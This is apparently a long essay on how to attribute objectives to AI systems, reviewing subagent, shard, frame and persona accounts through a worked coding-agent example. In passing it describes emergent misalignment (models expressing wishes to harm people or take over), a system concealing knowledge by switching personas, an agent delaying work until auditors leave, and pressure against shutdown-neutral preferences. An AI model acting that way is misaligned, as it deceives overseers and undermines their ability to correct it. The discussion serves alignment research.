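An equal mixture of the three rankings fits the coding agent's pooled data better than any single utility function with independent errors. It predicts the observed rate of two thirds for each pair, so its loss is 0.637 nats per choice, against 0.674 for the best Thurstone fit. No other mixture of rankings matches these rates. The three rates sum to 2, and no ranking can agree with all three majority preferences because they form a cycle, so every ranking in the mixture must agree with exactly two. Only the three rankings the agent follows do so. The evaluator can therefore recover all three without having recorded the contexts, but can't tell which one the agent will follow in its next choice.

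Most data are less informative about the mixture. If every pair came out at 50%, for example, the source might be an even mixture of finish-ask-report and its reverse, or of ask-report-finish and its reverse. The number of possible rankings also grows very quickly with the number of options, so anyone fitting a mixture to hundreds of outcomes has to restrict it to a few rankings, as Chawla and colleagues do for language models.

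### Committees with vetoes

A coalition can also lack a utility function without choosing at random. *Why Subagents?* (John Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that prefers any pizza topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, whereas an indifferent agent would accept either swap if it were free. The agent's preferences contain no cycle, so nobody can take its money through a series of trades that leaves it where it started. But a utility function over toppings can't describe its refusal to swap in either direction.

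A committee of two is choosing a pizza topping. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushroom, the other wants mushroom and doesn't care about pepperoni, and the committee accepts a change only if it makes neither of them worse off. Both accept a change from plain cheese to either topping, but the first member blocks a swap from pepperoni to mushroom and the second blocks the reverse.

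Wentworth argues that such a committee exists for any consistent (cycle-free) preferences over a finite set of options. The construction uses several complete rankings, chosen so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when every ranking places it higher. For the pizza, one ranking runs from cheese through mushroom and pepperoni to both toppings, and the other swaps mushroom and pepperoni, between which the agent has no preference. The smallest number of rankings needed is called the order dimension, which is 2 in this case.

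The same construction can handle preferences that depend on the past. Wentworth imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but the reverse when coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if the observer treats "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as different states. His main real-world example is a financial market. Traders who each maximise their own utility can form a market that nobody can exploit, yet the market may have no utility function, because its choices depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders. Two markets with the same prices can respond differently if their histories have left different traders rich.

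The result is general but gives limited information about any particular system. It shows that an observer can describe incomplete preferences as those of a committee, but not that the system contains one. A single agent that didn't know how two options compared might also keep what it had. Wentworth makes a stronger, empirical bet that a detailed scan of a human brain would reveal something closer to several negotiating optimisers than a single optimiser.

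His theorem also excludes cycles, so it cannot explain the coding agent's pooled choices unless the evaluator first separates the contexts. Within a single context the agent has a complete ranking, so no veto is needed. The veto rule would instead fit an agent that followed the software's default, whether that was to carry on or to stop, under both deadlines and audits. A forced choice between "A" and "B" would not reveal this pattern, because it has no default.

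### Whether the members would reach a bargain

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that the members of such a committee could do better by signing a contract, which would give the committee complete preferences. In their example, David and John share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

| Utility to | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Plain cheese |
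|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

John and David receive a few random offers to exchange their current pizza for another, and either can veto. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. The vetoes can leave them with mushroom, even though both prefer pepperoni.

Under the contract, John sometimes gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and David sometimes gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose this moves 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. Pepperoni is then 10 points more likely, mushroom is 10 points less likely, and the chance of anchovy is unchanged. Each person's expected utility rises by 0.1. The randomisation is needed because one kind of offer may come up more often than the other. If the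 pair had many chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni and few to swap mushroom for anchovy, an unconditional promise would leave David worse off.

Wentworth and Lorell call a committee's preferences strongly incomplete when it prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. They argue that the members of such a committee can always gain from a contract, and that preferences that aren't strongly incomplete already fit a utility function. A committee whose members keep making beneficial contracts should therefore end up behaving like a single utility maximiser.

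Whether the coding agent's incompleteness is strong depends on the options available. With only finish, ask and report, its three rankings are not unanimous about any pair, so under a veto rule the incompleteness is not strong, and a utility function that gives all three responses the same value represents it. This changes if there is a fourth response, finishing the task and leaving a clear note about how, which all three members prefer to finishing without a note. If they disagree about whether either is better than asking, the incompleteness is strong and there is room for a bargain.

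Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list several gaps in it. David and John ignore later offers when they accept or refuse a pizza, yet they sign a contract only because of them. If they did plan ahead, the value of a topping would change over time. For example, if many vegetarians were offering sausage for mushroom, mushroom would be worth having until the offers ran out. David and John might also disagree about which offers were likely and so fail to agree on terms.

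The argument is convincing about what the members would gain, but less convincing about whether real systems would capture those gains. Markets give some reason for doubt. Most economists think that real markets cannot be summarised by one utility maximiser, even though traders have lawyers, courts and a financial motive to complete the missing contracts. Wentworth and Lorell take this as either a challenge to the economists or an opportunity to make money. Another possible explanation is that bargaining costs too much. The parts of a neural network have no courts, but Wentworth and Lorell suggest that training could have the same effect as contracts by adjusting the parts' preferences directly. That would depend on whether the training tasks penalised the missed opportunities.

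The dispute matters in practice because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems easier to shut down. An agent that lacked a preference between being shut down and continuing to run might have no reason to interfere with its off switch. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, such an agent would be under pressure to acquire the missing preference.

### Latent agentic substructures

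Bargaining also features in a mathematical theory of subagents inside neural networks. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026; preprint 2025) represent each subagent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. They treat a higher probability as a stronger preference, and define the subagent's utility from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They justify this choice by pointing out that developers train language models to maximise the log-probability of text.

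They mainly study logarithmic pooling, in which the whole gives each outcome a probability proportional to

P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ,

where Pᵢ is the distribution of subagent i and the weights βᵢ add up to 1. A subagent benefits from joining the coalition if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own.

Suppose one subagent of a coding agent gives ask a probability of 80%, finish 19% and report 1%. Another gives ask 80%, report 19% and finish 1%. With equal weights, the pool gives ask about 90% and each of the others about 5%. The first subagent's expected utility rises from −0.540 to −0.509, and by symmetry so does the other's. Both gain because the pool makes ask, their shared first choice, more likely, although it makes each one's second choice less likely.

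Lee and colleagues prove that coalitions in which every member strictly benefits can exist with three or more possible outcomes but not with two. With two, the pooled probability lies between the members' own probabilities, so when one member gains because its favourite outcome becomes more likely, another loses. They also prove that such coalitions cannot arise under linear pooling, which averages the probabilities and is equivalent to letting one randomly chosen member decide. In the example, averaging would give ask 80% and each of the others 10%, and both subagents' expected utility would fall to −0.805. Even under logarithmic pooling, some sets of subagents cannot all benefit, whatever their weights.

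These theorems concern which coalitions would benefit their members, and they don't explain cycles. Taking logarithms turns the pool into a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If an evaluator offers the system two outcomes at a time and the system chooses each in proportion to its pooled probability, the choices will fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. This kind of coalition therefore behaves like one utility function plus noise when its members and weights are fixed.

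Another theorem shows that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be factored into two or any larger number of distinct subagents. So if a language model's output can be written as a pool of a helpful subagent and a hostile one, for example, that is no evidence that training produced either of them.

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", the claim that training a language model to adopt a helpful persona, nicknamed Luigi, can make an opposite persona easier to bring out. They prove that, under certain conditions, if developers increase Luigi's weight while keeping the overall distribution close to where it started, the weight of an opposing component must increase too. Otherwise, Luigi's extra influence would shift the distribution too far. They also prove that, in their model, bringing out the opposing component and then suppressing it reduces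 bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. They caution that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" name components of the probability model, which need not correspond to any identifiable circuit in a network.

### How reinforcement could form shards

In 2022, the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started instead with the learning process and asked what kind of parts it would produce. They called these parts shards. They proposed the theory for human values, and CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked at the time, gives friendship as an example. When a person sees a friend smile, her brain's reward system responds, and her brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to the reward, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. After many such events, being near friends reliably makes those thoughts more influential.

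*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, extends the idea to artificial systems trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely. This strengthens the computations that were active before the reward. Those computations were responding to something, such as a failing test on the screen, so they gain influence in similar situations. The programme aims to predict a system's values from the rewards it received and the circumstances in which it received them.

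When several shards are active, Pope and Turner describe them as bidding for plans. In a simple version, each shard assigns a utility to every option and the context sets the weights:

V(x, c) = w₁(c)u₁(x) + w₂(c)u₂(x) + … + wₙ(c)uₙ(x),

where x is an option and c is the context. In any one context, V is an ordinary weighted sum and ranks the options consistently. When the context changes, the weights change and the ranking may change with them.

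For example, suppose the coding agent has a completion shard, which values finish at 3, ask at 1 and report at 0, and a caution shard, which values finish at 0, ask at 2 and report at 1. Under a deadline, the weights are 0.8 for completion and 0.2 for caution, so finish scores 2.4, ask 1.2 and report 0.2. On an unfamiliar system, the weights are reversed, so ask scores 1.8, report 0.8 and finish 0.6. The agent follows these rankings in those contexts. No fixed utility function over the three responses can reproduce both rankings, because it would have to place finish both above and below ask.

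Unlike a list of rankings, the two shards also predict an order that the agent has not shown in any of the three contexts. As the deadline recedes and the completion shard's weight falls, ask should overtake finish at a weight of 0.5, and report should overtake finish at 0.25. Between those weights, the agent should rank ask first, finish second and report last. But the two shards can't explain why the agent ranks report first in the audit, because both value ask above report and no positive weights can reverse that order. The evaluator would have to add a third shard and point to something in the agent's training that could have formed it. Without that requirement, the evaluator could invent a new shard for every surprise.

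V is a single utility function if its options include the context, as in the nine-option function for the coding agent. But the shard account also explains why the values of those options should follow a pattern, because it attributes choices across many contexts to a few influences, each with its own history.

It is uncertain how closely real values follow this pattern. *Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares the theory with psychological and neuroscientific accounts of learning. The theory's emphasis on context resembles well-established forms of learning such as conditioning, but the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make the brain's learning of values less local. For instance, a person who decides that lying is wrong may apply the rule in situations unlike those where she learned it.

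### The maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) looked for shard-like parts in a 3.5-million-parameter network that another group had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares in the top-right corner. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

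To find out whether the network's choices followed a pattern, the researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged at a fork. They used three distances to predict whether the network would reach the cheese: the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and from the fork to the cheese, and the path distance from the fork to the cheese. The predictions were right for 82.4% of the mazes held back from the fit. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right for 71.4%, so using the distances removed a little over a third of the errors.

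This shows that the network's switching was partly systematic, but a single utility function could produce much of the same pattern. An agent that valued both the cheese and the corner and disliked walking would also go for the cheese more often when it was close. A single utility function less easily explains why the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped to predict the outcome even after the researchers accounted for path length. Walls make straight-line distance a poor guide to effort, so an efficient planner that knows the path should ignore it, while an influence triggered by seeing cheese nearby would still respond to it.

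The researchers then inspected the 128 grids of numbers, known as channels, that the network holds about halfway through its computation. They found 11 that seemed to track the position of the cheese. They tested these channels by replacing their values with ones recorded from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in only 11%. The channels therefore influenced behaviour mostly through the position of the cheese.

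Mini and colleagues could also redirect the network by changing one number out of 32,768. Setting one entry in one channel to a large positive value often sent the network towards the corresponding part of the maze. On small mazes, a measure of how readily the network took the path to a chosen square averaged 0.647 after an edit to one channel and 0.695 after an edit to all 11. Moving the cheese worked better than either edit, so they concluded that they had missed other parts of the network that respond to cheese.

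A final set of experiments used the difference between the network's internal states with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the top-right corner made the corner more attractive, but subtracting it did not make the corner less attractive. Subtracting the cheese difference and adding the corner difference together produced both effects without apparent interference, as one would expect if the two tendencies were at least partly separate.

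The study is strong evidence that one small network had more than one tendency and that researchers could influence them separately. It is weaker evidence that the 11 channels contain a goal, because they might only record where the cheese is, with the pursuit of cheese implemented elsewhere. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so they may have changed the network's information about the cheese rather than its goal. They also did not find channels for the corner comparable to the 11 for the cheese. A network trained from scratch on one game may also be a poor guide to a language model, which learns from a wide variety of text before any reinforcement learning begins.

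### When a shard is more than a name for a behaviour

The word "shard" can easily become a label for whatever a system has just done. If an evaluator sees the coding agent report its failure during an audit and says that a reporting shard was active, they have only redescribed the choice. Subagents have the same problem, because Wentworth's construction yields a committee for any finite set of preferences without cycles, and the factorisation of Lee and colleagues can produce as many subagents as the observer likes.

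Defenders of the coalition account can answer that a useful description doesn't have to locate its parts. The equal mixture of rankings predicts the coding agent's pooled choices better than a single utility function does, wherever the rankings are stored. This is a fair defence of using the mixture to summarise behaviour. But people who talk about shards usually also want to claim that training built a part, that the part will be active in certain new situations, and that changing it would change the behaviour.

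Those claims require different evidence. The evaluator would first use the agent's training record to predict where a reporting shard should be active, for example in security reviews as well as audits, and then test the prediction in situations new to the agent. She would also look for an internal component that was active in those situations and suppress it. If the agent then stopped favouring report in both audits and reviews but behaved as before under a deadline, she would have good reason to say she had found a part of the agent. If suppressing the component made the agent worse at everything, or had no effect, "shard" would still be only a name for the behaviour.

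## Objectives indexed to context

In each of its three contexts, the coding agent follows a single ranking without exception. An evaluator can therefore say that it has one objective under a deadline, another on an unfamiliar system and a third during an audit. This explains the agent's inconsistency across contexts without assuming noise or subagents.

### Why an objective might need a context

A barrister who defends a client on Monday and prosecutes someone else on Tuesday wants an acquittal on the first day and a conviction on the second. What she wants depends on the case, so it would be wrong to average the two days and conclude that she is indifferent to verdicts, or to treat Tuesday's work as a mistake. Language models are often in her position because developers train them to take on whatever task the prompt sets. A model that argues for a motion in one conversation and against it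 in the next has followed its instructions both times.

To represent such a system, the evaluator gives the utility function a second argument. The utility of option x in context c is u(x, c), and the system prefers x to y in that context exactly when u(x, c) > u(y, c). These values fit the coding agent:

| u(x, c) | Deadline | Unfamiliar system | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ask | 1 | 2 | 0 |
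| Report | 0 | 1 | 2 |

They reproduce all 900 choices, which neither the equal mixture of rankings nor the best Thurstone fit could do.

The numbers can be compared only within a column. The evaluator could double every number in the audit column without changing any prediction, so the two 2s for finishing under a deadline and reporting during an audit don't imply that the agent values these outcomes equally. The context-indexed account therefore avoids the untested comparisons between contexts that come with a single utility function over nine options. However, it can't be used to predict what an agent will do when it can choose its own context, for example by putting off a task until the auditors have left. An agent that did this would show a preference between contexts, and the evaluator would need a scale that covered both.

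### Choice with frames

Economists have a formal theory of choices that depend on their setting. In *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) model a chooser as a function that takes a set of options A and a frame f and returns the option chosen. A frame is information, such as the order of candidates on a ballot paper, that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. In many of their examples, each frame triggers its own ranking and the chooser takes the highest-ranked option available. The coding agent fits this description if its contexts count as frames.

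An agent's ranking can change with the frame even if its values stay the same. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a chooser needs a different amount of time to process each option. Suppose an agent values a full repair above a patch and a patch above a restart, and needs an hour to prepare the repair, ten minutes to prepare the patch and one minute to prepare the restart. It will choose the repair if it has two hours, the patch if it has half an hour and the restart if it has five minutes. An evaluator who indexed the agent's objective to the deadline would record three rankings, but one value function and three preparation times explain them all and predict what the agent will do with any other deadline.

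Holding the frame fixed doesn't always restore consistency. Suppose an agent prefers finish to ask and ask to report, but considers only the first two options on a list ordered report, ask, finish. It chooses ask when offered all three, but finish when offered only ask and finish. No ranking fits both choices, even though the list order and the limit on attention are the same. An evaluator who tested only pairs would find the agent consistent and wrongly predict that it would choose finish from the full list.

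Salant and Rubinstein warn against treating every feature of a situation as a frame. A matchmaker who picks a different man for each woman isn't showing a framing effect, because matching the same man with two different women produces two different outcomes. The coding agent's audit may also be a relevant fact rather than a frame, since auditors may need an accurate record of failures.

The evaluator has to record each context, whether it is a frame or a relevant fact. Without the contexts, an observer could learn only which responses the agent sometimes chooses from each set. Given any two of finish, ask and report, the agent chooses each one in some context. If it follows the same rankings when offered all three at once, it will choose each of the three in some context too. An agent that was indifferent between the three responses could produce exactly the same record.

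### Preferences that survive every context

An evaluator may still want to know what the agent prefers regardless of context. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a rule for people whose choices vary with irrelevant circumstances. Roughly speaking, x is unambiguously chosen over y, written xP\*y, if the person never picks y when x is available. An evaluator can adapt the rule to AI systems by attributing to the system only the preferences that hold in all relevant contexts.

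The relation P\* contains no cycles under weak assumptions. Suppose the coding agent never chose ask when finish was available, never chose report when ask was available and never chose finish when report was available. Then it could not choose any of them when offered all three. This argument requires that the agent must at some point choose from all three, so it does not rule out a cycle if an evaluator only ever offers pairs.

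Each of the coding agent's preferences reverses in one of the three contexts. It chooses finish over ask except on the unfamiliar system, ask over report except during an audit, and report over finish except under a deadline. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their criterion cannot settle every comparison, and it settles none of these. If the agent had a fourth response, stopping without telling anyone, and ranked it last in all three contexts, then finish, ask and report would each be unambiguously chosen over it. A developer might find this more useful than knowing which of the other three the agent favoured on average.

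The preferences attributed to an agent depend heavily on which contexts are relevant. Adding a context can remove a preference between options already compared but can never create one, so a single prompt telling the agent to choose the worst response could remove every preference. Random variation has the same effect, since one stray answer in 300 violates a requirement that the agent never choose y. In practice, an evaluator of language models would have to set a threshold, such as the model choosing y less than 5% of the time in each context.

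The rule also doesn't justify calling the surviving preferences the agent's objective. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a later overview, presents the rule as a way to define a person's welfare directly from choices, without assumptions about underlying objectives. Salant and Rubinstein think that even inferring welfare from choices requires a strong assumption. An AI system's preference might hold in every context because the same external constraint applies in every context. If the coding agent never deletes a user's files because its permissions prevent it, we can't infer from this what it would do with wider permissions.

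### Value rankings in moral dilemmas

Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*, tested how consistently nine language models keep their moral priorities when the situation changes. They used GPT-4o to write 3,302 dilemmas, each with five increasingly serious steps. At every step, the tested model chose between two actions after seeing the earlier steps and its own previous answers. Three language models, two of them among the nine tested, labelled each action with the moral value it served, such as care, fairness, loyalty or sanctity (a concern with purity).

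Some priorities held from the first step to the last, and others reversed. On average, the models chose care over loyalty in 81% of comparisons between the two, and Qwen-Plus's preference for care over loyalty strengthened from 81% at the first step to 86% at the last. Over the same steps, however, the rate at which Llama 3 70B chose loyalty over sanctity rose from 22% to 59%, and the rate at which it chose authority over liberty fell from 62% to 33%. If the evaluator counts majority choices, Qwen-Plus keeps its preference for care over loyalty through this change of situation, but Llama reverses both of its preferences.

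Wu and colleagues conclude that the models imitate statistical patterns in response to context instead of relying on stable moral principles. Their evidence for intransitivity is weaker than this conclusion suggests. DeepSeek-V3 chose care over sanctity 59% of the time, sanctity over fairness 57% of the time and care over fairness 52% of the time. These rates violate strong and moderate stochastic transitivity, but they contain no cycle. Each rate also comes from a different set of dilemmas, so even a chooser with fixed priorities could produce these violations. The later steps add new facts and raise the stakes, so a shift between steps may be a reasonable response to a different problem.

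Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, kept the situation constant and changed the wording. They combined four scenarios with three ethical schools, wrote three wordings of each combination, and gave the 36 prompts to three small open-weight models. They translated the 108 responses into formal logic and looked for contradictions between responses to different wordings. For prompts that emphasised duties, 25% of response pairs conflicted on average, and 78% did in a scenario about lying to a mother with dementia.

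The 78% is seven of only nine pairs, and the prompts differ in more than tone. One describes lying to the mother as a violation of duty and asks whether "this" is morally correct. Another describes telling her the truth and asks the same question, so a model could reasonably answer the two differently. In the example Nokhiz and colleagues work through, the right choice depends on motives and consequences in one response and on weighing honesty against harm in the other. They count this as an inconsistency, although most readers would find the two answers compatible. The study therefore shows that small models' moral explanations change with wording, but it gives a poor estimate of how often their judgements reverse.

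### Enough contexts can fit any choices

An evaluator who can invent contexts freely can explain any behaviour. Salant and Rubinstein prove a version of this for frames that nobody observes. They show that a frame-dependent chooser could produce any record of which options are sometimes chosen from each menu. They prove this by inventing one frame for every option.

In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002), the economists Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler show that n − 1 rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices from menus drawn from n options, if the chooser can consult a different ranking for each menu. Let x be an option that the chooser doesn't take from the full menu. Each of the other options gets a ranking that puts it first and x second. When the chooser takes one of these other options, the ranking that starts with it explains the choice.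 When the chooser takes x, the menu must be missing at least one other option, and the ranking that starts with the missing option explains the choice.

Ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more, and nine rankings can explain any pattern of choices from those menus. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler also show that as the number of options, n, grows, the proportion of choice patterns that fewer than n − 1 rankings can explain falls towards zero. If an evaluator can explain choices among ten options with only two rankings, the choices therefore have a good deal of structure. She learns nothing if she needs nine, since nine rankings would be enough for any pattern of choices.

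When every menu is a pair, two rankings are always enough to explain the choices. Any ranking and its reverse will do, because they order every pair in opposite ways. An evaluator could therefore have explained any answers Mazeika and colleagues received to their paired questions by saying that the model used one ranking for some pairs and its reverse for the rest.

To rule this out, the evaluator has to fix a small number of contexts before looking at the choices. She also needs a rule that assigns new situations to those contexts using only information available before the agent chooses. For the coding agent, she might count any prompt with a due time in the next day as a deadline and any prompt that mentions an inspection as an audit. A product demonstration in two hours would then be a deadline, so she should expect the agent to rank finish first. A security inspection would be an audit,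 so she should expect it to rank report first. If these predictions fail, she can't add demonstrations as a fourth context to explain the failure. Her rule also has to cover an audit that ends tonight, which meets both definitions. Shards with adjustable weights would blend the two influences, but an index has to select one context or add another.

Even with fixed contexts, a test with only three options is easy to pass. Suppose an agent's answers to the nine questions (three pairs in each of three contexts) were settled in advance by coin tosses. Six of the eight possible patterns within a context are transitive, so this agent would have a 42% chance of appearing consistent in all three contexts. With five options, the chance would be about 0.16%.

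### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) could supply a rule for assigning language models to contexts. The three authors work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and credit the central idea to several earlier writers. They argue that a language model, while learning to predict text, learns to simulate the people and characters who might have produced it. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users then mostly deal with that character. To predict how the system will behave in a new situation, an evaluator should ask what the Assistant would do there.

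The model also predicts that if developers reward a response to a prompt, the system will become more like the kind of character who would give that response. In one set of experiments, researchers trained AI models to insert security flaws into code that users had requested for ordinary purposes. The models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, a result known as emergent misalignment. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

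A sceptic can object that such explanations are too easy to produce afterwards. Most people who write insecure code are careless, so the persona selection model would also have fitted if the training had only made the models sloppy. The objection is weaker against another experiment, in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds then stated that the United States has 38 states. People who used those names mostly lived in the nineteenth century, and it is hard to think of another reason why training on bird names would lead to that statement. Marks and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which researchers altered the supposed cause. Adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the initial training text made the resulting assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse.

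Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. Researchers identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that was more active after training had produced emergent misalignment. Misaligned behaviour increased when they strengthened the feature and decreased when they weakened it. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests that the training drew on a type of character the network already represented. Marks and colleagues caution that features carried over from initial training may be easier to interpret than new ones, so this evidence may overstate the support for their model.

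Some behaviour doesn't fit any plausible character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, replied that the equation was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray the Assistant but had picked up contradictory expectations about it, like an actor given inconsistent stage directions. This explanation is reasonable for arithmetic slips, but their view that the network portrays a character would be very hard to refute if every strange output counted as a poor portrayal. They do say that text written for some other purpose, such as a coded message, would count against it.

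An evaluator who knows that a persona is active must still work out what it is like. The coding agent might resemble an employee who cuts corners when rushed but behaves well when someone is checking, or a conscientious professional who takes a deadline as permission to use her own judgement. Both characters could produce the nine choices in the example. The persona selection model suggests a test to tell them apart, though it does not predict the result. The evaluator could set a deadline and also announce that an inspector will read the logs, which would give only the first character a reason to change its behaviour.

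### Goals outside the persona

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether anything besides the persona has goals. At one extreme, the "masked shoggoth" view, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation with the Assistant inside it, and has no more goals than the laws of physics do. On an intermediate view, training produces a simple routing mechanism that switches between personas. This mechanism could keep users engaged by selecting whichever persona held their attention, even if no persona had that goal.

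Routing is a problem for anyone who indexes objectives to personas. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might simulate Alice for most questions and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth, so an evaluator could describe both characters' goals perfectly and still not discover that the system was concealing something, unless she also studied when it switches.

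In another experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised to assign one of two tasks depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a simple probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same tendency appeared across 50 versions of the experiment, whereas the network before Assistant training usually gave both outcomes about even odds.

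The Assistant's preferences evidently affected text that wasn't in the Assistant's voice. This is evidence against the strictest operating-system view, which holds that the network only predicts what a user would plausibly write. It doesn't establish that the network has goals of its own, because the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues consider both explanations and remain undecided.

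Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether personas will remain a good guide to behaviour. Networks trained from scratch to play chess or Go pursue victory without having learned any human character, so training by reward can create goals that don't belong to a persona. Longer reward training might do the same in language models. Such training expanded substantially in 2025, and they had the impression that their persona model had not become worse at predicting behaviour that year, but they give no measurement.

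### What bears the objective

Attributing an objective also requires specifying what has it. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which entities associated with a language model, if any, should count as minds. We can equally well attribute objectives to the candidates they consider.

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The network's weights, the fixed numbers that training produced | Behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent set of goals |
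| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware | Its character may change partway through |
| Instance-persona | The part of one conversation in which a single persona is active | Starts out with memories that another persona formed |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a model that produce a given persona, in every conversation where it appears | Its appearances in different conversations share no memories |

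Beckmann and Butlin set aside the model and regard the other three as serious candidates. They support the virtual instance by pointing out that a conversation contains more than its visible text. As a language model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results and consults them later. When Claude had to write a line of verse to rhyme with "grab it", it represented "rabbit" before it began the line, and this shaped the words that led up to the rhyme. If a different model took over halfway through the line, it would receive the words but not the plan, and might end with "habit". The plan is a very small objective that belongs to one model's processing of one conversation.

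The case for personas rests on evidence that they are more than passing roles. In a study that Beckmann and Butlin discuss, researchers asked three open-weight models to play 275 characters and recorded the models' internal states. Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, captured 70% of the variation between characters. In all three models, the most important dimension separated roles close to the default assistant, such as librarian, from roles such as ghost and demon. Beckmann and Butlin suggest, on evidence they describe as partial, that models tend to settle into a few distinct regions of this space, each corresponding to a persona. The model-persona view depends on this claim, because without clear boundaries nobody could say that the same persona had appeared in two conversations.

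In their own preliminary experiment, they gave the model Qwen 3 32B a long exchange in which it had come to describe itself as conscious. They then edited the stored results from its earlier replies, moving them about 15% towards the assistant end of the main dimension, and left the visible text unchanged. Asked ten times who it was, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original results and a language model with the edited ones. This suggests that the persona lasted at least partly because of stored results specific to that conversation, although the experiment covers only one model and one exchange.

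Whether the coding agent counts as inconsistent depends on what bears the objective. If the weights do, a single bearer made all 900 choices, and those choices form a cycle. If each conversation has its own objective and the evaluator ran every trial in a new conversation, no single bearer made all three choices that the cycle requires. But this consistency is trivial, since a bearer that makes only one choice can't contradict itself. If personas bear objectives, the evaluator must first establish whether the agent has the same persona under a deadline as it does during an audit.

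The most useful bearer of an objective depends on why someone is attributing it. A user who wants to know what the agent will do next needs the objective active in the current conversation. A developer deciding whether to release the weights has to consider every persona the weights can produce, including any that have not appeared in test conversations.

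## The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argued that a system has a certain objective if treating it as a rational agent with that objective reliably predicts what it does, however it works inside. On this view, the system does not need to have one ranking, several parts or a ranking for each context, which is where defenders of the earlier accounts look for an objective.

### Why prediction might be enough

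In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out that people reasonably and correctly attributed goals to one another for thousands of years while holding false theories about the brain. They add that an alien species with a completely different internal structure could plausibly have beliefs and desires if it behaved much as we do. If both points are right, having a goal can't consist in having a particular kind of brain state.

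Behaviour can also follow a goal closely while the means vary. A commuter who wants to be at work by nine takes the bus, hails a taxi if the bus is cancelled, and asks a neighbour for a lift if there are no taxis. Someone who knew only her physical movements would find it a coincidence that three such different mornings ended at the same desk. A sceptic who says that she could do all this without really wanting to get to work has to say what difference really wanting it would make. If the difference would show in her behaviour in some possible situation, a good enough test of prediction would already detect it. Otherwise, it is hard to see why anyone predicting her behaviour should care about it.

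Philosophers call this view interpretationism. An obvious objection is that the test is too easy to pass, since an apple falls just as it would if it wanted to reach the ground. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an attribution explains behaviour well only if it does well enough on three criteria taken together: how accurate its predictions are, how many circumstances they cover that the observer can specify independently, and how easy they are to derive. The apple's supposed desire fails because nobody can tell when the apple has it except by watching it fall. Attributing a desire for coffee to a person does much better. It lets us predict that she will go to the café, stop after a few cups and perhaps want coffee again tomorrow, which no one could work out from the physics of her atoms.

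### Physical, design and intentional stances

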